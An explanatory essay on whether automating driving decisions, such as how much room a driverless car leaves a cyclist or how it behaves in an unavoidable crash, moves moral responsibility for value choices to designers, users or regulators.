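# Does automating a decision change who is morally responsible for its value choices?

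## From many separate choices to one programmed policy

Automating a decision means letting a machine respond to situations that people used to handle themselves, one at a time. Some of these decisions depend only on facts, such as whether a traffic light is red. Others contain a value choice, which ranks or trades off the interests of different people, or one good against another, and which facts alone cannot settle. When a machine takes over a decision of this second kind, somebody has to make the value choice in advance for all the cases at once. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers disagree about who is then morally responsible for it.

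### Passing a cyclist

A car catches up with a cyclist on a two-lane road while another car comes the other way. The driver has to decide how much room to leave the cyclist, and no choice is best for everyone. Moving over brings her closer to the oncoming car, while staying where she is means passing closer to the cyclist. She can also wait until the road clears, but that delays her and anyone behind her.

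A little algebra makes the trade visible. Let S be the spare width of road once the passing car has taken up its own, and c the clearance on the cyclist's side. The clearance on the other side is then S − c, so every centimetre that the cyclist gains comes off the distance to the oncoming car. Engineers can estimate how likely a collision is at each clearance: call the probabilities P for the cyclist and Q for the oncoming car. The probabilities alone do not pick out a value for c. For that, someone has to say how bad each collision would be, H for hitting the cyclist and K for hitting the car, and then perhaps look for the c that makes

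P(c) × H + Q(S − c) × K

as small as possible. Crash data help with H and K up to a point, since they show how badly people get hurt. They cannot show whether a cyclist deserves extra weight because she puts hardly anyone else at risk. Minimising the total is itself a value choice, because one could instead cap the risk that any single person has to bear, or add a term for the minutes that passengers lose.

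Hardly any driver would describe her own driving this way. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, observe that human drivers settle such matters intuitively and case by case. The danger in any one pass is tiny, so the choice feels like a matter of skill or manners. Normally nobody records it either, so to find out how much room drivers in Melbourne leave, researchers had to fit a measuring device to the bicycles of 60 cyclists. The device registered more than 18,000 passes, according to *More than a strip of paint needed to keep cyclists safe* (2019), a summary of the study. One pass in 17 came within a metre of the cyclist, and 124 came within 60 centimetres. These drivers were imposing risk on cyclists, some much more than others, and probably few could have said afterwards how much room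 they had left.

In the Australian Capital Territory, the law sets a minimum distance for passing cyclists and lets drivers choose how much more room to leave. CASR's study *Evaluation of bicycle passing distances in the ACT* gives the minimum as more than one metre on roads with limits up to 60 km/h and 1.5 metres on faster roads. In the study, drivers broke the rule in 2.7% of passes on the slower roads.

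Much of the writing on driverless cars has dealt with unavoidable crashes in which the car must hit one person or another. The World Economic Forum's *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (2018) argues that thinking through such extremes cannot answer the questions that ordinary traffic raises. Suryana and colleagues asked 18 specialists in automated driving about an ordinary case. A passenger is hurrying to a meeting when the car comes up behind a slow cyclist. The opposite lane is empty, but a double yellow line forbids overtaking. The specialists put safety first, allowed some flexibility about the line, and also weighed efficiency and comfort. Replies from 18 people, recruited largely through professional contacts, cannot establish the right answer, but they do show how many interests a routine overtaking manoeuvre involves.

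### Written and learned policies

A driverless car has no driver whose habits can determine the gap, so its maker needs a programmed policy, which is a fixed response to each kind of situation, set in advance. The system's designers are the people and firms who decide how it will respond, including managers as well as programmers. Its users are the people who own, ride in or operate it, or who would have made the decision without it.

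In a written policy, people spell out the rules. *Controlling vehicle lateral lane positioning*, a Google patent, describes such a policy for this problem. The computer identifies the objects near the car's path, estimates their size, position and speed, and calculates when the car will be alongside each one. It then looks up each object in a stored table that assigns a distance to each kind. Cyclists, motorcycles and pedestrians get a large distance, a slow-moving car gets less than a fast one, and moving objects get more than stationary ones. When several objects compete for the same space, the method gives each distance a weight and computes a path from the weighted distances. Those weights play roughly the same role as H and K above. A patent shows what a firm wanted to protect, which may differ from what its cars do, but the cycling site road.cc reported that Google's car gave cyclists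 extra space when it spotted them in the lane.

A learned policy is one that a system acquires by training on data, such as recordings of human driving or scored practice runs in simulation. Nobody types in a passing distance, and it may be impossible to find one in the finished software. The designers still choose the recordings, the scoring and the tests that the system must pass before release. Training on human driving can also reproduce human habits. A system that copied Melbourne's drivers faithfully would pass one cyclist in 17 at less than a metre, although no one at the company had decided that it should. Written rules can also draw on habit, as do the patent's proposed rules of thumb that mimic human behaviour. A single car can combine the two kinds of policy, for instance when a learned component proposes a path and a written rule rejects any path that comes too close to a bicycle.

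Rodríguez-Alcázar, Bermejo-Luque and Molina-Pérez conclude in *Do Automated Vehicles Face Moral Dilemmas?* that neither lawmakers nor engineers can straightforwardly determine how an automated car will respond to everything it meets, because the car's system learns from experience. But people can determine which values the system must trade off, and within what limits.

### What automation changes

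Driverless taxis already operate on a large scale. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, by its own figures (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It operated in 14 cities in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and Bloomberg's city-by-city estimates add up to more than 3,600 cars (Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go service had reached 30 cities by October, some of them only for testing, and its cars drove about 34 million automated kilometres in the third quarter (杨 [Yang], 2026, *百度Q3财报*).

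Waymo gave 1,528,823 rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to the most detailed recent figures, which come from the state's regulator (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove 33.3 million miles in the state in the third quarter, 47.9% of them with no rider aboard to whom a passing cyclist could complain.

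Compared with a population of human drivers, a fleet of this kind differs in five ways that bear on responsibility.

- The time available grows. A driver has a few seconds to judge the gap. Designers have months, and can look at crash statistics or ask cyclists before any car sets off.
- One setting covers a great many cases. Suppose that a narrower gap adds one collision in every ten million passes (the figure is invented). A driver who passes a thousand cyclists a year could expect to cause one such collision in ten thousand years. A fleet that makes a hundred million passes should expect ten.
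- A record exists, or at least can exist. Anyone with access to the table in a written policy can read off what a cyclist gets. For a learned policy the record consists of training data, scores and test results, which take more work to interpret. Either way the company may keep it private.
- Fewer people decide. One firm's staff, with regulators looking on, replace thousands of drivers who never consulted one another.
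- Revision becomes quicker. To widen the gap that human drivers leave, a government has to pass a law and hope that people obey. A company can change its software or withdraw a service. In November 2026, after California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, the company paused driverless freeway rides in every one of its markets.

The fifth difference needs some qualification, because a firm can change a policy in a day and still fail to get the behaviour it wants. Sataua reports that California acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had taken corrective action over similar incidents in May. The policy also doesn't settle every case in advance, since human staff help the cars remotely when they run into trouble. Hubbard reports 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about one for every 200 miles.

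Rodríguez-Alcázar and colleagues think that replacing many deciders with one rule changes the type of question. A driver who weighs safety against speed asks what she should do, given other people's interests, which is a moral question. Whoever fixes the same trade-off for all cars asks what "we" should do about our shared ends, which they classify as a political question. The distinction is useful because a reasonable answer for one driver may be a poor rule for a country, but it does not settle who is responsible. They accept that people can also assess a political decision morally, and where the law sets only a minimum distance, a company may have answered the political question before any community has discussed it.

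### Kinds of responsibility

People mean several things when they call someone responsible, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings. Suppose a car passes a cyclist with 80 centimetres to spare, a gust pushes her sideways, and the car's wing mirror knocks her down.

Causal responsibility concerns what brought the fall about. The steering and the gust both contributed, and perhaps so did the council that built a narrow road. *Commentary on "Three Scenarios with Self-Driving Vehicles"*, a teaching text, points out that the range of causes is wider with a driverless car, because legal and economic incentives help to explain why the car behaves as it does. Causing harm is not enough for blame, since the gust helped cause the fall but cannot be blamed for it.

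Blameworthiness means deserving blame for an act or an outcome. A driver who squeezed past to save ten seconds plausibly deserves blame, as does a manager who knew that 80 centimetres was dangerous and kept the setting because it shortened journeys.

Answerability is a weaker notion. A person or company is answerable for a choice if others can rightly ask for the reasons behind it, whether or not blame is due. The cyclist may ask the driver why she came so close, and may ask the company why it allows its cars to. If the company answers that a bus had drifted over the centre line, it has given its reason and may deserve no blame.

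Liability means being legally required to pay for harm or subject to punishment for it, and it can exist without blameworthiness. For example, product liability law can require a manufacturer to compensate the cyclist for harm caused by a defect, even if no one at the company was careless.

Forward-looking duty is what someone ought to do from now on. After the accident, the company may have a duty to widen the gap, and the council a duty to widen the road, even if neither did anything wrong. The teaching text ties these duties to roles: makers should test their cars and be open about the cars' limits, regulators should shape designs and roads in ways that no single customer could, and drivers should stay within those limits.

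Moral responsibility for a value choice mostly means being blameworthy and answerable for it. A court can assign legal liability without changing who is blameworthy or answerable.

Most accounts of blameworthiness include two conditions, which philosophers commonly trace to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person controlled what she did, though accounts differ on what control involves. A driver who swerves into a cyclist during an unforeseeable seizure does not meet this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what she was doing and that it might cause harm. A driver who hits an unlit cyclist on a dark road may not meet this condition, unless she was going too fast to see what any careful driver would have seen.

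Automation divides the two conditions, control and knowledge, among different people. Designers control the setting and may know a great deal about its effects, but they do not steer the car on the day and do not know about the cyclist. A passenger is there on the day, but typically controls little beyond whether to take the ride and does not know about the table of distances. Partial automation falls in between. The teaching text compares a driver whose car still requires her attention with one who could reasonably believe that the car would cope by itself, and assigns more responsibility to the first. Philosophers also disagree about whether people deserve more blame when a close pass ends in a fall than when an identical pass does not, a difference they call resultant luck.

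The title question has four main answers. The first is that responsibility moves to the designers, because they now make the value choice deliberately, with time to think, and their choice governs every case. The second is that it stays with the users, individually or collectively, because they choose to use the system and the designers act on their behalf. The third, more pessimistic answer is that there is a responsibility gap, in which the harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. The fourth is that automation doesn't shift responsibility, because people are still responsible for their own choices, including the choice to build, sell or ride in a driverless car.

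## The view that responsibility moves to the designers

The philosopher Patrick Lin argues in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars* (2016) that people who program driverless cars cannot plead that they had no time to think, as a driver who hits someone in an emergency often can. He concludes that programmers and manufacturers take on a responsibility to make better decisions than a startled driver would.

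### The lost excuse

Lin's main example is an animal on the road. He cites estimates that deer alone cause more than a million car accidents a year in the United States. To respond well, a driver would need to know whether a truck is close behind her, because braking could then be worse than hitting the animal. She would also need to know what lies beyond the verge, whether anyone is coming the other way, and how many people are in each car. In a typical emergency she has a second or two, so Lin starts from the premise that she has neither the time nor the information to find the least harmful response. If she swerves into an oncoming car carrying a family, people excuse her, and Lin thinks a criminal prosecution is unlikely, because a split-second reaction shows no forethought, malice, negligence or bad intent.

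The people who program the car make a value choice when they assign a cost to each thing it might hit. Lin points out that they do so under "no truly urgent time-constraint", so they do not have the driver's excuse.

The point about time is stronger than the point about information, because designers know the general pattern of accidents but not the circumstances of a particular one. Lin concedes that the sensors of his day could not provide the information needed to answer many of the questions in his example. Designers can still decide which sensors to fit and what the car should do when it lacks that information.

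Lack of time also excuses a driver only in an emergency. A driver who comes up behind a cyclist on a clear road can wait, so nobody excuses her for lack of time if she squeezes past at 80 centimetres. Automating this manoeuvre therefore removes no excuse, and the case against the maker rests simply on the fact that the maker now chooses the gap.

A designer can lack an excuse and still not deserve blame, because people need excuses only for things they have done wrong. If she picked a sensible policy and the car later injured someone in a case that no available policy would have handled better, she has a justification and needs no excuse. But unlike the startled driver, she can't decline to give her reasons. Lin asks for roughly this when he urges the industry to explain in advance the reasoning behind its key algorithms.

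In an email to a journalist, Lin calls it "wishful thinking" for makers to hope to avoid the choice altogether (reproduced in *When a robot takes the wheel, who's in charge?*, Stanford Center for Internet and Society). The reason, according to Hübner and White (2018) in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, is that in an unavoidable crash the car will do something, whether someone programmed the response explicitly or it results from how the car's controls work. This reasoning applies to learned policies as well as written ones.

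Davnall (2019) raises a more technical objection in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*. She argues that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving, given how tyres grip and how little information the car will have. If so, many supposed value choices in emergencies have a factual answer. Lin thinks that a wet road or a tailgating truck can make hard braking the worse option. Even if Davnall is right, her result applies only once a collision threatens. Physics does not settle earlier questions, such as how fast to approach a blind corner or how much room to leave a cyclist.

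### Deciding at the planning stage

Lin often writes of "the programmer", as though one person had taken the driver's place. Nyholm and Smids (2016) describe the new decision differently in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, which criticises the popular comparison between driverless cars and the trolley problem. The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in which, for instance, someone must choose on the spot whether to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. Nyholm and Smids argue that a human driver's emergency resembles that situation more than programming does. In their view, a driverless car only carries out decisions that people made at the planning stage, even when it seems to decide in a split second, and those earlier decisions matter most morally.

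Groups usually do the planning. Nyholm and Smids list ordinary citizens, lawyers, ethicists, engineers, risk experts and manufacturers, who have to negotiate a solution and can consider anything that seems relevant. These groups also have to reason about risk. If a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for a self-driving car with five people inside, the car might be able to escape only onto the pavement, where an elderly man is walking. Unlike in a trolley case, where everyone's fate is certain, the car can only estimate the truck's weight, the grip of the road and the chance that the man will jump clear. Some people who would refuse to kill him for certain might accept a 1% chance of killing him to save the five, so the designers need a view on how high a chance is acceptable.

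They reject leaving such cases unplanned, because that would mean knowingly giving up a responsibility to control what happens in traffic. They add that planning may call for a different standard, since minimising the expected number of deaths seems more suitable as a rule for programmers than as a test of what a frightened driver did.

This supports Lin on timing but complicates his conclusion. A policy chosen under risk can be right and still lead to someone's death. When a group decides, it may also be hard to find one member who made the whole choice, which raises a separate dispute about whether anyone can be blamed. Nyholm and Smids leave open who is responsible, but they expect people to shift responsibility for past accidents from drivers towards manufacturers. If that shift is justified, the people who must get the design right will more often be held responsible when it fails.

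### The comparison with murder

Lin also makes a stronger claim, using a case in which a driverless car has stopped at a junction while children cross in front of it and a pickup truck comes up fast from behind. The car has been instructed to avoid rear-end collisions when it safely can, so it turns right, and the truck hits the children. A driver might have done the same in panic, but the programmer wrote the instruction a year or more earlier. Lin writes that the deaths could be construed as premeditated homicide if she did so deliberately, or as gross negligence if she was unaware of the possibility. He repeats the comparison between driver and programmer in Stanford CIS's *What Autonomous Cars Can Teach Us About Driving*. The comparison conflates forethought, intention and targeting.

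Designers do have forethought. Lin says in Stanford CIS's *Self-Driving Cars Will Teach Themselves to Save Lives* that when people program the ethics in beforehand, the result is "a deliberate decision". Forethought makes a killing worse when someone planned the death, but a hospital that decides before an epidemic who will get the ventilators has also thought ahead about deaths, and people would be more likely to blame it for having no plan.

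Intention is harder to establish. In a passage that appears in Stanford CIS's *Should a driverless car kill the kid or the retiree?*, Lin wrote, "We mean for that to happen," and called premeditation the difference between manslaughter and murder. Criminal law mostly draws that line by the killer's intention or indifference to life, though many American states use premeditation to grade murders. The obvious objection is that planning for a contingency is not intending it, since a designer who decides how the car will swerve hopes that it never has to.

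Lin could answer that a conditional plan is still a plan. A burglar who plans to shoot the owner if she wakes up is not innocent just because he hopes she will stay asleep. But the purpose of the plan also matters. The burglar shoots to disable the owner, so a miss would defeat his purpose, whereas the dodging car's manoeuvre works just as well if the truck stops in time and the children walk away. Philosophers distinguish between harm that someone intends, as an end or a means, and harm that she merely foresees. Nearly all crash programming involves harm that is foreseen but not intended, so the comparison with murder fails.

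The designer could still deserve blame for recklessness or carelessness. Lin's two options leave out a designer who foresaw the danger and accepted it because the same instruction would prevent many more injuries than it caused. Such a designer may have done nothing wrong. In the junction case, she probably did do something wrong, since another line of code telling the car to stay put while people are crossing in front of it might have removed the danger with few drawbacks.

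Targeting means picking out a kind of person or vehicle to bear the harm. Lin imagines a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Minimising deaths means hitting the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive, and that penalises her for taking care. This seems unfair even though the designer would prefer that nobody got hurt. The complaint is about how the rule distributes risk, so it does not depend on the designer's intention. In Stanford CIS's *Your Car May Be Programmed to Kill You*, Lin speaks of cars that deliberately target people "or put them at greater risk". The second phrase also covers choices made outside crashes, such as a table that gave cyclists less room than cars.

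Some differences in treatment are fair. Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, reports that Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen allow more risk to fall on someone whose own recklessness created the danger. He also reports John Harris's objection that cars that select victims would in effect punish people and condemn them to death.

A random choice might avoid targeting. Lin suggested using a random-number generator for such decisions in a talk abstract published by the ASU College of Law. When the robotics site Robohub polled its readers about the two motorcyclists, 45% wanted the car to brake and leave the rest to chance, and another 3% wanted a random-number generator. Only 10% chose the rider without a helmet, and 2% chose the rider with one. The respondents weren't a representative sample of the public, and braking isn't a fair lottery,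 since the riders' positions determine who gets hit. Lin finds random choice troubling because it decides between lives without deliberation when there may be reasons to prefer one outcome.

Some invented figures show what a real lottery would cost. Suppose that a collision kills a helmeted rider 40% of the time and a bareheaded one 80% of the time. Always hitting the helmeted rider gives 0.4 expected deaths per crash, with all the risk on her. A coin toss gives

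0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

With a coin toss, the helmeted rider's risk of death falls to 20% and the other rider's rises to 40%. Wearing a helmet makes a rider safer again, but every five such crashes cause one more death on average than before. A company that installs the coin toss has decided that fairness is worth those extra deaths, and it is responsible for that decision.

### Germany's Ethics Commission

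The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by Germany's transport minister, gives the clearest official statement of this view. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Daimler and Volkswagen. In the tenth of its twenty rules, the Commission states that accountability passes from the driver to the companies that make and run the technology, as well as to those who decide on infrastructure, policy and law. When a driverless system is used as intended, the Commission holds the manufacturer and operator accountable. Where a driver can still override the system, it wants the design to make clear at every moment who is in charge.

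The members define responsibility as a duty to account for the system's decisions and actions, to assume liability and, if necessary, to accept legal consequences. This definition covers answerability and liability but not blame. They compare crash-avoidance systems with airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the maker is not liable if it did everything reasonably expected of it to reduce the risk.

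The Commission's view of dilemmas is close to Lin's point about the lost excuse, but it draws on criminal law. Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others in an emergency acts unlawfully, but not necessarily culpably. Courts decide this afterwards, in light of the special circumstances, and the Commission's eighth rule holds that nobody can readily turn such a judgment into a general instruction written beforehand. Unlike Lin, the members don't liken programmers to murderers. They want makers to design cars so that dilemmas do not arise, and they doubt that any program for a genuine dilemma could be ethically beyond question.

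One of their examples is a car on a hillside road with children playing ahead. A human driver could choose to drive off the cliff herself. A programmer might make the right choice for her, but it would still be an "external decision". In a similar case from Lin, a car is about to hit a school bus, and each of the 30 people involved has a one-in-three chance of dying. Staying on the road means ten expected deaths, and driving off the cliff means one, so a rule that minimizes expected deaths sends the car off the cliff. If the car is instead about to hit a car with five people in it, and each of the six people involved has a one-in-ten chance of dying, staying means 0.6 expected deaths, and the same rule keeps the car on the road. Lin objects that the passenger never agreed to the rule or even heard of it.

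Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the Commission, says in TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that programmers should not decide who lives and who dies. But the car will respond somehow, as Hübner and White point out, so no rule can stop designers from affecting who dies. Under the Commission's ninth rule, designers may not base the car's response on age, gender or physical condition, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members were surer about who is accountable than about what that party should do, and they could not agree about cases in which several people are already in immediate danger and the car can save only some of them.

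The tenth rule also names public bodies, which raises the objection that designers are not the only ones who decide. Regulators license the cars, and legislatures set limits such as the minimum passing distance in the Australian Capital Territory. But the maker can still choose any distance above that minimum. A regulator that approves the choice becomes responsible for approving it, but this doesn't make the maker any less responsible for the choice.

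Buyers could also decide, if the car had an adjustable ethics setting. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, imagines one customer who sets the car to protect him above all and another who sets it to minimise overall harm. He warns that even if this cleared the manufacturer of responsibility, users might bear all of it. Nyholm and Smids doubt that the decision would stop being collective, since people would first have to agree to let owners choose the setting. They also think cars with different settings would be harder to coordinate and less safe. The maker would presumably still choose the range of settings and the default.

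### Safer roads, different victims

In *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars* (*Wired*, 2013), Lin questioned whether designers could answer every complaint by pointing to lives saved. About 32,000 people a year were then dying on American roads. If driverless cars halved that number, he wrote, they might do it by saving 20,000 people while being implicated in 4,000 new deaths, so some people would die who would otherwise have lived. In his extreme version, the cars save all 32,000 original victims but kill 31,000 others, a net gain of 1,000 lives that few would accept easily.

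Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the probabilities when it is made, not on how it turns out. A traveller who has good reason to think flying is safer than sailing is prudent to fly, even if the plane then crashes. Seat belts and glued-in windscreens occasionally kill someone, for instance when a windscreen delays a rescue, but having them was still in that person's interest. On this view, even Lin's extreme case looks acceptable, although the 31,000 people who die are all different from the 32,000 who would have died otherwise. If the risk is spread evenly over some 320 million Americans, each person's yearly risk of death falls slightly from 1 in 10,000.

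Lin himself had offered part of this answer. He wrote that if the victims are now a matter of chance, there is no apparent reason why they should be these people and not others, and nobody has a right not to be an accident victim.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin attach the condition that no identifiable group may face a higher risk than before. If, to use invented figures, total deaths fell from 32,000 to 16,000 while deaths among cyclists rose from 700 to 900, with no more people cycling, the cyclists would have a serious complaint. A company's overall safety record therefore cannot show that this condition is met without figures for each group. It is also unclear how finely to sort people, since almost any new system will raise the risk for some narrowly defined group, such as people who cross at a particular junction.

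The German Commission, which had heard Nida-Rümelin as an expert, relied on similar reasoning but set a stricter test. It wrote that programming cars to minimise casualties could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure". It compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. Very few actual policies would meet this test. Giving cyclists a wider gap, for example, would fail it because the car moves closer to oncoming traffic.

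### What passes to the designers

The European Commission expert group report *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* treats accountability, culpability and legal liability under separate headings, and Lin's argument bears on each differently.

The view that responsibility moves to the designers is strongest on answerability, or who can be asked to give reasons for a decision. The driver of an automated car no longer chooses how much room to leave a cyclist or which way to swerve, so nobody can sensibly ask her why the car left a cyclist 80 centimetres. The people who set the car's policy had time to find reasons for it, and the cyclist can ask them for those reasons even if nobody gets hurt.

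The duty to do better from now on also passes to the designers, because they can change the policy. Companies seem more willing to accept this duty than to accept fault. Nyholm recounts that Google admitted partial responsibility when one of its cars hit a bus in 2016, and promised to make its software better at predicting buses. Tesla denied all responsibility for a death that year in a car on Autopilot, but promised to improve its sensors. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Arizona in 2018, the company offered her family a settlement and suspended testing in the area.

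Blameworthiness passes to the designers only if they chose badly when they could have known better, for example by putting an identifiable group at greater risk without good reason or by leaving out a cheap safeguard. If they chose well, choosing in advance does not make them blameworthy.

The argument gives legislators a reason to place more legal liability on manufacturers, but it does not itself change who is liable, and legislators have other reasons to consider. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, for instance, would limit manufacturers' liability if full liability would stop them from developing cars that save lives.

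## The view that responsibility rests with users, singly or together

If manufacturers pay only part of the cost of accidents, someone else has to pay the rest, and Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin turn to the people who use the cars. Users benefit from each trip and expose cyclists and pedestrians to some danger. One could therefore ask each user to watch the road and step in when necessary, ask all users together to pay for the harm, or let each user set her car's priorities.

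### A duty to watch and intervene

If a user has a duty to take over when something goes wrong, she can deserve blame for failing to do so. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin see a good case for such a duty as long as it saves lives. In their example, driverless cars cut accidents by 15%, and attentive users would lower the death rate by another 15%. The duty would make the cars much less useful, since nobody could sleep on the way, ride home drunk or send the car off to park itself, and many disabled people could not use one. But their main question is whether people can actually do what the duty requires.

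They doubt that users could reliably intervene to prevent accidents. German cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. They imagine a user watching for an accident that comes about every 2 million kilometres, since driverless cars would have to be safer than the German cars to be acceptable. At 50 km/h, that distance takes 40,000 hours. Someone who rode for an hour a day would wait more than a century for the accident she has to prevent, and in the meantime she might cause one by taking the wheel unnecessarily.

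These figures somewhat overstate the tedium, because cars need help more often than they crash. Waymo's cars stop for remote assistance about once every 200 miles in California. But in those cases the software has already detected a problem. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin worry about dangers that come without warning, and do not object to a duty to intervene after a timely warning.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin object to the state imposing the duty anyway, borrowing an argument from the legal theorists Simester and von Hirsch. When the state convicts someone, it tells the public that the person did wrong, and people have a moral right that the state not say this of them falsely. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin extend the point to negligence. If users typically cannot see the danger and react in time, then announcing that a user's inattention killed someone is a form of defamation, and it is worse coming from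 the state. They would accept the duty for an interim period, while people can still make a difference.

Even if this argument is right, a court could still truthfully find a user guilty of sleeping when she had to keep watch, just as courts convict drunk drivers who hit nobody. But if staying awake would have changed nothing, the court could not truthfully say that her sleep caused the death.

According to *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish 2019), misplaced blame of this kind has a long history in automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who had little control over a system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

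One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its own readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning came back. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor on other aircraft, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to the certification rules, under which an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so only the pilot is left to blame if the handover goes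 badly.

She finds the same pattern after Elaine Herzberg's death in Arizona. Uber's software had misclassified Herzberg. The Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped the car in time, but they were off whenever Uber's software was driving. The local police chief still said early on that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later charged the driver.

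Elish picked her cases to illustrate the idea and relied heavily on press coverage, so they cannot show how common such blame is. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. In that case, the manufacturer's software was blamed rather than the technicians. An operator whose control is limited may also still have some. Police believed that Uber's safety driver had been streaming a television programme, and if so, she could at least have looked up. Still, showing that an operator was responsible requires evidence about what she could have done, not just that she was in the seat.

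### Sharing the cost

A user who cannot intervene in a self-driving car has still chosen to travel by car, knowing that cars sometimes kill people. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject holding her personally responsible whenever her car crashes, because she did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. They prefer to have all users share the cost of accidents caused by well-maintained cars, through a tax or compulsory insurance that might depend partly on mileage.

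In the simplest version, if accidents cost C in a year and all the cars together travel M kilometres, a user who travels m kilometres pays

C × m / M.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people travel equally far and their cars cause 100 accidents costing $500,000 each. If everyone shares the cost equally, each person pays $50. If users were personally responsible, 100 of them would owe $500,000 each and the rest nothing, although all had taken the same risk.

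The $50 is a charge for taking part in a practice that harms people. A user owes the same amount whether her car harms no one that year or kills someone, so paying it does not admit fault for a particular death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin say explicitly that such users have done nothing blameworthy. Users carry the costs of an activity that benefits them.

The levy on users settles who pays, but it does little to help a cyclist find out why a self-driving car passed her with 80 centimetres to spare. The million users have never discussed that distance together, and most of them could not find out what it is. They could set it through a legislature, but they would then be acting as voters rather than users, alongside people who never ride in these cars.

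If users paid for everything, manufacturers would also have less reason to improve their cars, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin keep some liability for manufacturers, especially in cases like the Ford Pinto. They describe the Pinto as a car sold with major safety defects that the company knew about and thought too expensive to fix. A levy that rose with each model's accident record would also give manufacturers some incentive to improve their cars, because buyers would avoid models that cost more to insure.

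### Who should be in danger

Money paid after a crash can't help anyone who died in it. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen applies a similar idea of fairness to the crash itself. In his example, Jerry maintains and updates his self-driving car, but through freak circumstances it veers off the road towards Janey, who is sunbathing in a park. The car can either hit Janey or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside.

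Kauppinen doesn't blame Jerry, but thinks he has lost a little of his claim not to be harmed. Jerry chose to travel in a heavy machine, should have known that this might put someone in danger, and could have avoided it without unreasonable hardship. Janey made no such choice, and it would be unfair for her to bear the consequences of his. A human driver in Jerry's position might be permitted to save herself, because morality may not demand that people sacrifice their own lives. The programmer is a third party whose own life isn't at stake and who has no special duty to either of them, so Kauppinen thinks she must by default direct more of the risk at Jerry. Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, she might even have the car choose at random, with a 4/5 chance of risking Jerry's life and 1/5 of risking Janey's.

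This is also his reply to Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin. Bad luck may free a user from blame, but it does not follow that a bystander should suffer the harm in the user's place.

The principle is harder to apply to other passengers. A child in the back seat did not choose to travel, and a disabled person with no other way to reach a doctor may have had no reasonable alternative. Kauppinen doubts that cars will soon be able to judge who acted recklessly, and judging who had a good reason to travel would be just as hard for them.

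The manufacturer poses a further difficulty because it also knowingly creates the risk and makes money from it, but no way of steering the car can direct the harm at its shareholders. Jerry may have a weaker claim to protection than Janey and still be less responsible for the danger than the company that built the car. The designers also decide whether to follow Kauppinen's principle, so they remain answerable for the policy even if users' actions give them a reason to adopt it.

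### The ethical knob

A user could make part of the value choice herself if the car had a control for it. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a dial with three settings for unavoidable crashes. On the altruistic setting, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. On the egoistic setting, it always protects its passengers. On the impartial setting, it counts everyone equally and minimises the number of deaths.

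They have a legal reason for giving the dial to the passenger. A driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save her own life can plead necessity, a defence for people who break the law to escape a grave danger. A programmer who writes the same response in advance is in no danger herself, and it is controversial whether the defence covers someone who chooses between strangers. The dial returns the decision to a person whose own life is at stake, so the defence may apply. Responsibility for these fundamental choices would then lie with users, who might still owe compensation and would presumably pay higher insurance premiums for the egoistic setting.

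The dial would not restore every excuse a driver has. Someone who sets it at home has time to think, so by Lin's reasoning she cannot plead panic, as a startled driver could.

Since real crashes involve probabilities, Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial that slides. Let x be the weight on the passenger's life and 1 − x the weight on a pedestrian's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and going straight would kill the pedestrian with probability q, the car swerves when

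x × p < (1 − x) × q.

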